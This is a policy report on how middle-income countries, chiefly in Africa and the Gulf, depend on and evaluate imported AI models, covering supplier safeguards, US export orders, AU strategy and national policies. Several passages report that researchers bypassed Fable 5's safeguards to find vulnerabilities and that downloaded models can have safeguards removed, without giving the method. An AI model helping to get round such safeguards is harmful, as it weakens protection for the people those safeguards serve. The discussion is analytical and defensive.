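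Chinese companies compete strongly on price and openness. Microsoft, a competitor, estimates that DeepSeek has 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. These are mostly places where American services face restrictions or people have limited access to foreign technology. DeepSeek's share is low in North America and Europe, and minimal in South Korea and Israel, where alternatives are already established. DeepSeek use in Africa is two to four times as high as in other regions, but its share there could still be small, so most African AI users may well use something else.

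DeepSeek hosts a free chatbot and also publishes open-weight models, which anyone may adapt under a permissive licence. A Kenyan student who uses the chatbot sends questions to DeepSeek's service, but a Kenyan company can run the weights on its own machines without sending DeepSeek anything, and may sell the result under another name. Market shares based on chatbot use would miss that company's customers, so Chinese models may be more widely used than such figures suggest.

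Existing telecoms links help Chinese suppliers find customers. Microsoft reports that DeepSeek and the Chinese technology company Huawei promoted DeepSeek's chatbot in Africa through partnerships and connections with telecoms services. Huawei has long supplied infrastructure to MTN, Africa's largest telecoms company, and the two signed a new strategic memorandum in March 2026, according to NTU's *Growing Chinese influence in African fintech*.

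India and the Gulf states are newer suppliers of AI. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) argues that their expanding offers, along with China's, give countries of the Global South new choices. But some of what India sells depends on American models. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), one of India's largest technology companies, is bringing Claude to businesses in India and abroad under a partnership with Anthropic. A bank in another country that buys an AI service from TCS may therefore depend on both TCS in Mumbai and Anthropic in San Francisco.

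### What supplier safeguards protect against

A country without evaluators can still get a good deal of protection from a hosted model. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A clinic in Kenya that used the model benefited from that work without testing anything.

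These safeguards work in layers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and uses separate, smaller AI systems, called classifiers, to check what users ask and what the model answers. If a classifier detects a potentially harmful cybersecurity task, it blocks the response. Staff also look for patterns of misuse afterwards. A supplier can see attacks on customers in many countries, which would be difficult for any single national agency, so it would make little sense for fifty governments to separately build the same defences against a threat such as AI-assisted hacking.

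Fable's strongest safeguards address dangers such as cyberattacks and would not detect a wrong dose of malaria medicine. Governments that worry more about such everyday harms therefore get the most protection against risks that concern them less. Safeguards may also work less well in languages with little training data.

A supplier also chooses how cautious to be on behalf of customers everywhere. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. This is a reasonable trade-off, but it affects some customers more than others. If the model refuses to help with legitimate security work, a large bank in London can give the job to its own specialists, but a small bank in Ghana may not have any.

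Monitoring for misuse can conflict with privacy. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. For the health ministry, this would mean leaving parents' questions about sick children with a foreign company for a month. Anthropic is developing a system that would run its checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, which would partly resolve the conflict.

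This protection is not assured once someone has downloaded a model, because users can remove its safeguards. Microsoft itself warns that open models can spread widely with little oversight. The argument that suppliers protect countries that lack evaluators therefore applies to hosted models, and it weakens as a country relies more on downloaded ones.

### How the United States switched off a model in June 2026

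Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. It gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

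The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same vulnerabilities. The order therefore took away an American product, but the ability that had caused the concern was still available in other models.

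The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had worked with American officials on a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Programmers in Lagos and Jakarta had to accept those extra refusals, although neither the Nigerian nor the Indonesian government had a part in the decision.

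The damage was probably modest for many customers, since Anthropic's other models stayed available and those who could switch lost some quality rather than their whole service. But the episode shows that a customer can lose a hosted model within hours, for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in American export controls and advised AI companies and their customers to plan for continuity.

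Greenberg Traurig also suggested that companies consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Such checks could leave foreign customers more exposed to losing access. In June, American customers lost access to Fable too, which gave Anthropic and the government a strong reason to settle the matter quickly. If suppliers can reliably identify foreigners, a future order could cut them off without affecting American customers.

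Wealth did not protect importers from losing access. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that two American companies, Dragos and Cisco, kept access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those cut off. When the US government first allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, it limited access to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). These partners were American organisations.

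### Whether more suppliers give buyers more control

Competition helps a buyer most when switching is easy. A ministry that designs its health service to work with several hosted models can change supplier fairly quickly, provided it tests the new model. A government that has bought a full package would find this much harder. The American export programme may become more flexible, because on 30 November it began letting companies apply for support for a single deal without offering every layer of the package.

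A large market also gives a government bargaining power. Indian officials argued in spring 2026 that AI in banking, telecoms and critical infrastructure could not run on foreign-hosted systems, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears* (2026). India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and NDTV's *Anthropic Announces Expansion In India, AI Agent Claude Now More Accessible* reported that Claude can now run inside the country through Amazon's cloud service, with local data processing and audit controls. Demand from Indian banks and insurers may have mattered as much as official pressure. A country with only a few thousand paying customers would probably not get the same treatment.

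Local hosting gives India more control over its data than over the model. Anthropic can still change or withdraw Claude when it runs on computers in India. Local hosting would not have kept Fable 5 running in June either, because the American order covered foreign nationals wherever they were.

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) argues that poorer countries have to adopt systems designed for very different societies, while companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu set standards that everyone else must follow. *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026) similarly argues that most of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI. Open-weight models weaken this argument somewhat, since a Nigerian company could build GovGuide on Llama and adapt it to Nigerian languages. But the company could do this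 only because Meta chose to publish Llama, and Meta has no obligation to publish its next model.

Having a choice of suppliers also does less for safety when buyers can't compare the products. A health ministry may have offers from American, Chinese and Indian suppliers, all promising accurate medical advice in its main languages. If it can't test those claims, it will have to choose by price, reputation or diplomatic ties. Suppliers then have little commercial reason to improve their systems' answers in those languages.

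### Who gets the most restricted models

In November 2026 Anthropic again released one model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, but organisations have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 and pass vetting as cyberdefenders or life scientists, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains. A country without Mythos loses very little for most work, and the loss is concentrated in cybersecurity and some biology. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. The difference came from tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened.

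There is a good case for restricting such a model, because it can find weaknesses in software, which helps attackers as well as defenders. The restriction gives some protection even to countries that have no access, since criminals who want to rob Kenyan banks can't simply sign up for the model. But defenders in those countries have to work without a tool that some defenders elsewhere have.

India is the clearest example of a middle-income country that obtained access. In April 2026 its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued a high-severity warning about frontier models, and an official confirmed that the government was negotiating with Anthropic, according to ThePrint. Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026) reported that by late May, companies including TCS and Infosys were testing their software for weaknesses that Mythos might find.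 Infosys was particularly concerned with preparing fixes for Finacle, its widely used banking software.

In early June Anthropic extended Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Outlook Business' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?* (2026) relays a Financial Times list of 14 countries joining the programme. Thirteen are rich, and the other is India. The list may be incomplete, so one or two more middle-income countries could have joined.

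India's access was also narrow. KNN India put the number of Indian organisations with access in single digits, including both public and private bodies, and described CERT-In as a possible recipient. Regulation Asia's *India Bars Banks from Using Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Security Fears* reported a ban on its use by banks. Even a country that wins access may therefore not let its most exposed companies use the model.

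Two features of the selection make it hard for smaller countries to qualify. Each organisation had to meet security requirements before it could start, according to MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* (2026). Anthropic also estimated that, for most participants, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Global companies and very populous countries can reach that number, but a water utility in Ghana can't, even if an attack on it would be a disaster for everyone it serves.

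South Africa could learn about flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model but, as far as public reports show, could not use the model itself. TechCentral's *Anthropic to brief financial regulators on Mythos AI risk* (2026) reported that Anthropic would brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries and central banks, about weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system. South Africa's central bank and treasury both have seats on the board. A briefing can warn them about a type of flaw, but it doesn't let them use Mythos to search South African banks' software for it.

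Anthropic has tried to spread the benefits without giving more people direct use of the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how, in August, the company began building Mythos 5 into security products that give customers a list of repairs but don't let them ask the model to write an attack. A hospital in Nairobi could gain a lot from such a product. Countries also benefit indirectly when widely used systems become safer. For example, banks around the world rely on the payments network SWIFT, which was among the organisations that received Mythos Preview.

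Such products are much less useful to a government that wants to evaluate the model. The government's experts can use Fable to test whether the safeguards hold, but they can't easily measure what the model could do without them. For that they need Mythos or special access from Anthropic. The company has been expanding its programme for critical infrastructure with the US government, and has said safety-testing organisations around the world will be among its priorities as the programme grows. Until some of those organisations are in middle-income countries, governments there will have to rely on others' assessments of how dangerous the strongest models are.

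## What have African governments decided to do?

African governments have adopted a continental AI strategy, announced a $60 billion fund and written a growing number of national plans. In most of these documents, governments treat AI mainly as a means of development. They also promise safety work, some of which would help a health ministry check an imported model for itself. By December 2026 they had kept few of these promises, though several deadlines had not yet passed.

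### What the African Union promised on safety

The main continental plan is the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). Ministers from the member states adopted it in Accra in July 2024, and it covers 2025 to 2030. Most of its fifteen action areas concern the spread of AI, for example in farming, schools, clinics, public offices and start-ups. It is not a treaty, and each member state has to carry it out through its own national strategy.

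The strategy's chapter on safety deals mostly with harms that Africans can already see, such as disinformation, hate speech, illegal surveillance, fraud and cyberattacks. Elsewhere, the strategy also gives the African Union (AU) Commission, the union's executive, the task of leading African participation in debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI".

The strategy includes technical standards for safe and secure AI among its fifteen areas of action, but its list of safety measures doesn't say who should write those standards. In April 2026 the African Union Peace and Security Council, the AU's main security body, still called for the "progressive development" of rules suited to African conditions (*Communiqué*, 2026). So common standards are probably at an early stage at best.

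Under the strategy, the Commission was also supposed to host a yearly conference on AI safety and security, but it does not appear to have done so yet. A year after ministers adopted the strategy, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) still proposed a yearly AU forum on the subject.

The expert group on peace and security exists under another name. The Peace and Security Council asked for an advisory group on AI in June 2024, a month before ministers adopted the strategy, and Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance* treats this group as the one the strategy proposed. The Commission published the group's terms of reference in February 2025. The group has nine members, according to TheCable's *Samson Itodo appointed to AU advisory group on AI*. Itodo, a Nigerian democracy campaigner, now chairs it and has a four-year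 term. More than a year after the terms of reference were published, the council noted progress on a policy brief but asked the Commission to speed up the group's main study and a common African position. Both concern war, elections and government, so even when they are complete, ministries will not be able to use them to judge whether an imported model works.

A fourth promise in the strategy, a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, comes closest to providing evaluation capacity. The centre would analyse risks to political systems and critical infrastructure. In April 2026 the council directed the Commission to "explore" an African centre of excellence on AI in general, which suggests that no safety centre was close to opening.

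It is too early to call all of this a failure. The strategy's first phase, which includes choosing the centres, runs to the end of 2026. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects start in 2028. But the section on resources contains no sum of money. Responsibility is also scattered, since one AU department oversaw the strategy and another set up the advisory group. Dersso and Habu (2026) warn in *From Optimism to AI Realism* that the union's many initiatives could produce a fragmented policy.

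The council also asked for industrial policies that bear directly on imported AI. These would support keeping data in Africa, transferring technology and disclosing source code. The stated aim is to help Africa catch up, rather than to test the AI it buys. Source code would be of limited use for testing a language model because the model's behaviour depends mostly on its trained weights. An evaluator would usually learn more from extensive access to the running model.

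### The $60 billion fund

In April 2025, ministers and officials from 52 African countries signed a declaration in Kigali, Rwanda. AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces the text, which states that a $60 billion Africa AI Fund "will be established" with public, private and philanthropic money. The signatories also endorsed an Africa AI Council and a scientific panel to study AI's risks and opportunities on the continent.

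The declaration lists no contributors, individual amounts or starting date. There appears to be no public total of the money committed to the fund. A year after Kigali, the Peace and Security Council was still asking the AU Commission to speed up the creation of an "African Fund for AI". This may be a separate fund, since the Council's communiqué mentions neither the declaration nor the $60 billion figure. Until someone reports commitments, that figure is best understood as a target.

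The fund is supposed to pay for infrastructure, companies, training and research. allAfrica reported that the aims are to lift 11 million people out of poverty and create 500,000 jobs a year by 2030. Evaluation is not on the list of uses, although the declaration refers to a "safe" AI economy. One-thousandth of the target would be $60 million, which could employ many evaluators.

### Five countries compared

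National governments have to turn these plans into rules and budgets. Over a dozen African states have adopted some kind of national AI policy since Mauritius published the first strategy in 2018, according to *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), an allAfrica article by the technology law scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u. The table shows where five countries stood around mid-2026.

| Country and income group | Main aims | Legal position | Body in charge | Testing of imported models |
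|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya (lower-middle) | Local expertise; AI for public services, schools and clinics | Draft law tabled | Draft law would create an AI commissioner | Digital plan calls for assurance of safety before wide use |
| Nigeria (lower-middle) | AI in African languages | Considering a law | Digital economy ministry | No published accuracy figures for its chatbot, GovGuide |
| Egypt (lower-middle) | AI in government, start-ups and language technology | Strategy since 2021; considering a law | Communications ministry | Absent from the AU's summary of the 2021 strategy |
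| South Africa (upper-middle) | Wider use, local innovation, equal access | Draft policy withdrawn | Communications department | Withdrawn draft expected systems to be auditable |
| Rwanda (low) | To be "Africa's AI lab" | Policy since 2023 | Technology ministry, with a centre that supports government use | Policy suggests procurement guidelines for trustworthy AI |

Progress on AI policy does not closely follow income among the five countries. Rwanda, the poorest, has had a national policy for three years, while South Africa, the richest, does not have one. None of the five had a general AI law in force by June 2026.

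The table has little on testing and lists no programme to evaluate foreign models. Rwanda's procurement guidelines may be its most practical idea. A government that can't yet regulate every AI product can still set conditions for the ones it buys, including a right to test them in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language.

Nigeria's language work could also help with testing AI models, though that is not its main purpose. tech.africa's *Five African governments back African-language AI push* describes a continental initiative that builds on Nigeria's N-ATLAS language programme. Nigeria's digital economy minister, Bosun Tijani, presented the initiative as a matter of sovereignty. Recordings and texts in Hausa or Yoruba can train a model, and speakers can turn some of them into test questions. Developers would have to keep these questions out of the training data, or a model could score well because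 it had already seen the answers.

At a summit in Nairobi in May 2026, African governments and France issued a declaration supporting African language models, local datasets and open-weight systems (Techweez, 2026). This would reduce dependence on hosted models but give African developers more maintenance and safety work.

Public money is harder to compare, because the large sums in the news often come from abroad. Segun and colleagues mention a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced in 2024, but this is corporate investment, not a budget for Kenyan regulators. Yilma and Mutung'u found that some African countries have yet to create or fund the institutions that their AI strategies depend on.

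Yilma and Mutung'u doubt that new laws will solve this. Many African countries passed data protection laws but did not appoint a regulator, or left the regulator without the means to enforce them. Kenya and Ethiopia now propose AI laws modelled on the European Union's, which sort systems by risk, ban the most dangerous and set requirements for others. Yilma and Mutung'u say Africa needs AI legislation, but they object to copying rules designed for "mature digital markets, well-resourced regulators, and rights aware consumer populations". A regulator under such a law would have to decide how risky an imported system is, and if it could not test the system, it would have to rely largely on what the supplier said.

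### South Africa's invented references

South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026. The draft called itself "a work-in-progress" and a point of departure, according to UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026). The government had originally planned to adopt the policy in the 2025/26 financial year, which ended ten days before the draft appeared.

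*The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), an analysis by the international law firm DLA Piper, lists four oversight bodies that the draft proposed: a national commission, a regulator, an ethics board and an ombudsperson. The draft also proposed an "AI insurance superfund" to compensate people harmed by AI when it was unclear who was liable. Organisations using AI would have needed systems that auditors could examine, and a named person or entity accountable for them. The firm pointed out that the draft didn't define the audit requirements or explain who would pay for the superfund.

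The news site News24 then found that several academic sources in the reference list did not exist. DLA Piper reported that at least 10% of the references were fictitious, while ITWeb (2026) reported up to six. Language models are known to invent plausible references, so officials had probably used one without checking its output. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced the withdrawal on 26 April. "It's a major embarrassment," he said, quoted in Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026).

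Malatsi formally withdrew the draft in a notice dated 12 June. By then the department had suspended two officials as a precaution while it investigated, and it was enforcing an internal policy on how its staff use AI. It planned to send a revised policy to Cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027. It still wanted to finish the policy in the 2026/27 financial year, which would leave less than three months to collect comments, consider them and obtain approval.

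The affair is good evidence of weak review inside one department. Checking whether an article exists takes a few minutes and no technical knowledge, yet the draft went out for public comment without anyone catching the error. A department with this weakness would struggle to coordinate four new bodies, especially if they had to check the claims of AI companies.

The invented references are much weaker evidence about South Africa's technical ability. DLA Piper notes that South African companies already build sophisticated AI, including large language models, and that the country has more organisations working on AI innovation than any other in Africa. A shortage of AI experts did not cause the mistake. Courts in the United States and universities in Europe have also failed to catch AI-generated material, so the problem is not limited to middle-income countries. The invented references gave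 readers reason to distrust the research behind the proposals, but they don't show that the proposals were bad.

The government also deserves some credit for the quick correction. A journalist could read the draft because the government had published it for comment, and the minister withdrew it within 16 days. South African law on personal data, cybercrime and access to information continued to apply in the meantime. The harm was mostly delay, since rules for high-risk uses of AI were due in 2026/27 and will probably come later.

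### Eleven countries out of 41

The broadest comparison of African governments' work on AI safety comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries. Segun and colleagues, several of whom also compiled the index, used it to examine 41 African countries. Only 11 showed any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, and Africa had the lowest average score of any region in this area.

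Researchers counted a country as active if they found evidence of at least one of three things: government frameworks, government actions, or work by groups outside government. Kenya was the only African country with all three. Part of its evidence was a passage in its Digital Masterplan, a national technology plan, which says AI systems should be shown to operate safely before wide deployment. The standard was low enough that a country could count as active without having tested any models, so the number with working evaluators was probably well below 11.

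On the other hand, researchers may have missed unpublished work, such as tests inside a bank or a university. The index's evidence ends in 2023. Since then, Kenya has joined the Network of AI safety institutes, Kenya and Ethiopia have introduced draft laws, and the AU has set up its advisory group. A count today would probably find more than 11 active countries, mainly because there are more documents and institutions to count.

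Segun and colleagues also say that policies may not lead to testing, partly because researchers in Africa often lack the computing power for the large automated evaluations that AI safety institutes run. The continent has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. At the time of writing, no African country had a dedicated safety institute, and Segun and colleagues proposed creating one for the continent.

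### What Kenya's agreements offer its evaluators

Kenya has gone further than most in seeking foreign partners for this work. An opinion piece in Mwananchi, a Tanzanian newspaper, credits Kenya with leading the Network's efforts to test models for bias and accuracy in languages such as Swahili. Published test results would be better evidence, since the piece celebrates Kenya's ambitions. In September, Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported that the country is also due to lead a regional project.

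On 22 September 2026 Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic covering skills, research, public services, education, health, and "AI safety and evaluation", according to Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026). The declaration also recognises that Africans need more capacity to take part in evaluating advanced AI. Kenyan law will govern any government data that later projects use.

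The declaration is an umbrella framework under which ministries and agencies can negotiate specific programmes with the company. Those later agreements will determine whether Kenyan evaluators get special access to a model. To do more than score its answers, they might need a version of Claude without its usual safeguards, enough free use to run many thousands of test questions, and permission to publish unfavourable results. The declaration would also cover a programme that offered only training and discounted subscriptions.

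Kenya could also ask for information about misuse. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the signing came days after Anthropic had named Kenya in a threat report. Such reports describe misuse that a company has detected on its own service, most of which Kenyan authorities can't see themselves. An agreement to warn them quickly about cases involving Kenya could be as useful as extra access for testing.

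Kenya's agreement with the European Union, reported on 27 November, concerns computing, a different part of evaluation capacity. *EU and Kenya Agree AI Cooperation and Close Data Adequacy Talks* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a plan to connect the two sides' AI ecosystems and explore a shared computing facility for Kenyan start-ups and researchers. The two sides have so far agreed only to explore the facility. If they build it and reserve some time for evaluations, researchers could use it to test open-weight models at scale, but not to look inside a hosted model.

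### Development first or safeguards first

African officials who put development first start with people's unmet needs. In her foreword to the continental strategy, Amani Abou-Zeid, then the AU's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, wrote that AI could help solve some of Africa's most urgent problems in health, farming and education. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said the agreement with Anthropic would help ensure that advances in AI "strengthen our institutions and drive inclusive growth". Jane Munga, who studies African technology policy, observes in *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships* (2026) that the United States frames AI as a geopolitical contest, while African plans present it as "a tool for socioeconomic development".

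There are good practical reasons for this position. Patients at a clinic with no doctor may be better off with an imperfect AI service than with none, so waiting for a full testing system could harm their health. People also learn to judge a technology by working with it, so a country that uses little AI will train few engineers who could later evaluate it. And if officials spend scarce money on a regulator that never gets enough staff, their country may get neither the benefits of AI nor protection from its risks.

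Those who want safeguards early reply that African countries have less room for error. In a statement published by the African Union (2025), the chairperson of the AU Commission said of dangers to peace and security that "left unchecked, AI will amplify these threats." Segun and colleagues argue that AI's risks to Africans may be more severe because institutions are weaker and resources scarcer. They cite Kenya's 2022 elections, when AI-altered audio and social media bots spread false stories and worsened ethnic tensions. Dersso and Habu think the AU has begun to move from optimism to "realism", though they want it to pay more attention to autonomous weapons, jobs and biometric surveillance.

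Thigo is also partly in this camp. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) reports that he said at a meeting in February 2026 that bad outcomes for Africa would include AI systems that create dependency instead of building capacity. Few people on either side want only growth or only rules. The two sides differ mainly over what to do first with limited staff and money.

There is a reasonable case for waiting to set up a new regulator, because regulators are expensive and Yilma and Mutung'u's evidence on data protection suggests that many would exist mostly on paper. The case for waiting is weak for a contract clause that lets a ministry test a system before using it, since the clause costs much less and is easiest to win before the ministry signs.

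In February 2026 Anthropic announced a three-year partnership to bring AI to Rwanda's health, education and public sector systems. Rwanda's technology ministry, MINICT, describes it in *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI* as a commitment to responsible and locally relevant AI. Ayantola Alayande, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance and one of Segun's co-authors, disagreed in Devex's *Is Anthropic building Rwanda’s AI future*, saying the announcement was about "adoption, really, rather than building local capacity". He also warned that training government programmers on Claude could tie Rwanda to one supplier, and argued for investment in local computing and in systems that governments control.

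That training could still help with evaluation, because people who build services with Claude will learn where it fails. How much it helps depends largely on whether they may test Claude independently and publish what they find. The parties had not released the details of the agreement when Devex reported on it, so Rwandans could not check whether it gave their health ministry that right.

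## Why do the Gulf states not fit the pattern?

In the first three months of 2026, 70.1% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) used generative AI, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). This was the highest rate of any economy the company measured, and the American rate was 31.3%. Because the UAE is also rich, it can help show whether a lack of money keeps countries from testing the AI they use.

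Microsoft has a direct financial interest in the UAE, which tops its ranking. Microsoft (2025) put its spending there at $15.2 billion between 2023 and 2029, including $1.5 billion for a stake in G42, the leading Emirati AI company. But Microsoft's estimate of AI adoption in the UAE would have to be wrong by more than half for the true level to be as low as the American one, so the country is very probably an early and heavy adopter.

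In the AI diffusion ranking that Microsoft published in late 2025, only the UAE (59.4%) and Singapore (58.6%) were above 50%. The other Gulf states (Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman) were all below that level, despite being rich.

### State strategies and state companies

The three Gulf states with the largest AI plans have each written a national strategy, set up a company to carry out much of the work, and paid for models that handle Arabic well.

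| Country | Aims in its national strategy | State-backed companies | Home-built models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | To be a world leader in AI by 2031 | G42 and the investment company MGX | Falcon, Jais |
| Saudi Arabia | By 2030, a place among the top 15 countries in AI, 20,000 specialists and about $20 billion of investment | Humain | ALLaM |
| Qatar | To apply AI across the economy, with work on education, data, jobs, research and ethics | Qai | Fanar |

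These stated aims resemble the African ones. The main difference is that Gulf governments own large investment funds and can spend without waiting for donors. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, which it launched in May 2025, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund created Qai that December. MGX, which G42 and the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala founded in 2024, has bought a stake in OpenAI. The Gulf states are therefore part-owners of the American AI industry as well as its customers.

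The Gulf states still import the strongest models. Microsoft uses its data centres in the UAE to offer its own models and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and open-source developers. G42 is building its largest computing cluster, Stargate UAE, for OpenAI, according to a company statement in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. Emirati engineers get practice in training models by working on Falcon and Jais, and that skill is also useful for testing. But a ministry in Abu Dhabi, like one in Nairobi, has to get frontier models from abroad.

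### Capacity announced and capacity built

Companies measure an AI data centre by the electrical power it can draw. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt (GW) campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest such project outside the United States. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster, and its first 200 megawatts (MW) were due to start operating in 2026.

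*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that builders had completed two buildings for those 200 MW by early December 2026. Al-Ittihad's *«جي 42» تستكمل مرحلة إنشائية رئيسة في مجمّع الذكاء الاصطناعي الإماراتي الأميركي* (2026) described the milestone more cautiously, as the end of major construction stages. The campus therefore had about 4% of its announced capacity built, but neither article established that this part was running, since a finished building may still lack chips, cooling or customers.

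War may change the rest of the plan. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states in 2026, damaging two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, cited officials and executives who expected the later phases to become a network of sites across the country, some underground. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. Electricity is another constraint. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

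In Saudi Arabia, Humain plans more than 6 GW of data center capacity and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors in September, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). At Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt, the full plan would need about $180 billion. The American company xAI is the first customer for one of Humain's planned sites, of roughly 500 MW, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42*.

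Some of the Gulf's computing capacity has been running for years. By November 2025, Microsoft had accumulated chips in the UAE equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, and had American licences to import the equivalent of 60,400 more. Evaluators could do a great deal of testing with even a small share of that capacity, so a shortage of computing power can't explain limited testing in the UAE.

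### What the United States asks for in return for chips

The Gulf depends on American permission for its chips, and G42 has made concessions to get it. The Next Web reported that G42 removed equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and moved work onto Microsoft's cloud before Microsoft bought a stake in G42 and took a board seat. The UAE government later agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres.

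When Microsoft invested in G42 in April 2024, the two companies signed a binding agreement drafted in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. It commits them to meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. They must also check who their customers are, much as banks do. According to The Next Web, the agreement lets Microsoft audit G42's use of the technology.

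The American government added conditions of its own. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met what the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* called "rigorous security and reporting requirements". In January, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of making these requirements public. Outsiders will find it hard to judge the safeguards until they can read the requirements.

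G42 built what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment to house the chips. American officials acknowledged at a March 2026 meeting with their Emirati counterparts that it was already operating, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* describes G42's plans to verify the chips' location, track them cryptographically and continuously show how customers use them.

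These concessions have eased the UAE's access to American chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that a rule effective 10 July 2026 moved the UAE from two country groups that face tighter American export controls to a more favourable one. Even so, only approved entities can receive advanced chips. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* quotes the UAE's ambassador as saying that the first chips under the two countries' agreement arrived in May.

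A Gulf state with large data centres comes under closer foreign supervision than a poorer country that rents a hosted model. This supervision has some value for safety. An unknown customer who wanted thousands of chips to train a dangerous model would have to pass identity checks, and American officials would be more likely to notice if chips were diverted to a banned buyer.

But the published conditions mostly concern who has the chips, where they are and who uses them. An official can know that a chip is in Abu Dhabi without knowing whether the model running on it gives parents the wrong dose of a medicine in Arabic. The Microsoft agreement does cover responsible AI, but the companies that sell the services also implement it. The reports go to the American government and business partners, so an Emirati patient or a Kenyan customer may learn nothing from them.

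### Who tests AI in the Gulf

None of the six Gulf monarchies belongs to the Network of AI safety institutes. Kenya does, although it has far less computing power. Singapore, also a member, is a closer comparison because it is small and rich and uses AI almost as much as the UAE. Segun and colleagues note that it set up a safety institute after the first AI safety summit in 2023. Since a country can use AI heavily and also have a public testing body, the Gulf states' absence probably has more to do with priorities or diplomacy than with resources.

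A country outside the Network may still test models, for example through a cybersecurity agency or central bank that keeps the results to itself. Three kinds of work are public, but none is independent testing of frontier models by a national body that publishes its findings.

Universities have done some of the Gulf's best AI safety evaluation work. Researchers at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi, helped create a set of nearly 5,800 Arabic questions for testing models' safeguards. They judged answers on sensitive subjects from both a government's and an opposition's point of view, because a reply that an official considers safe may look like censorship to a dissident. Work like this adds to evaluation capacity, and a British or American institute would struggle to do it without Arabic speakers who know the region.

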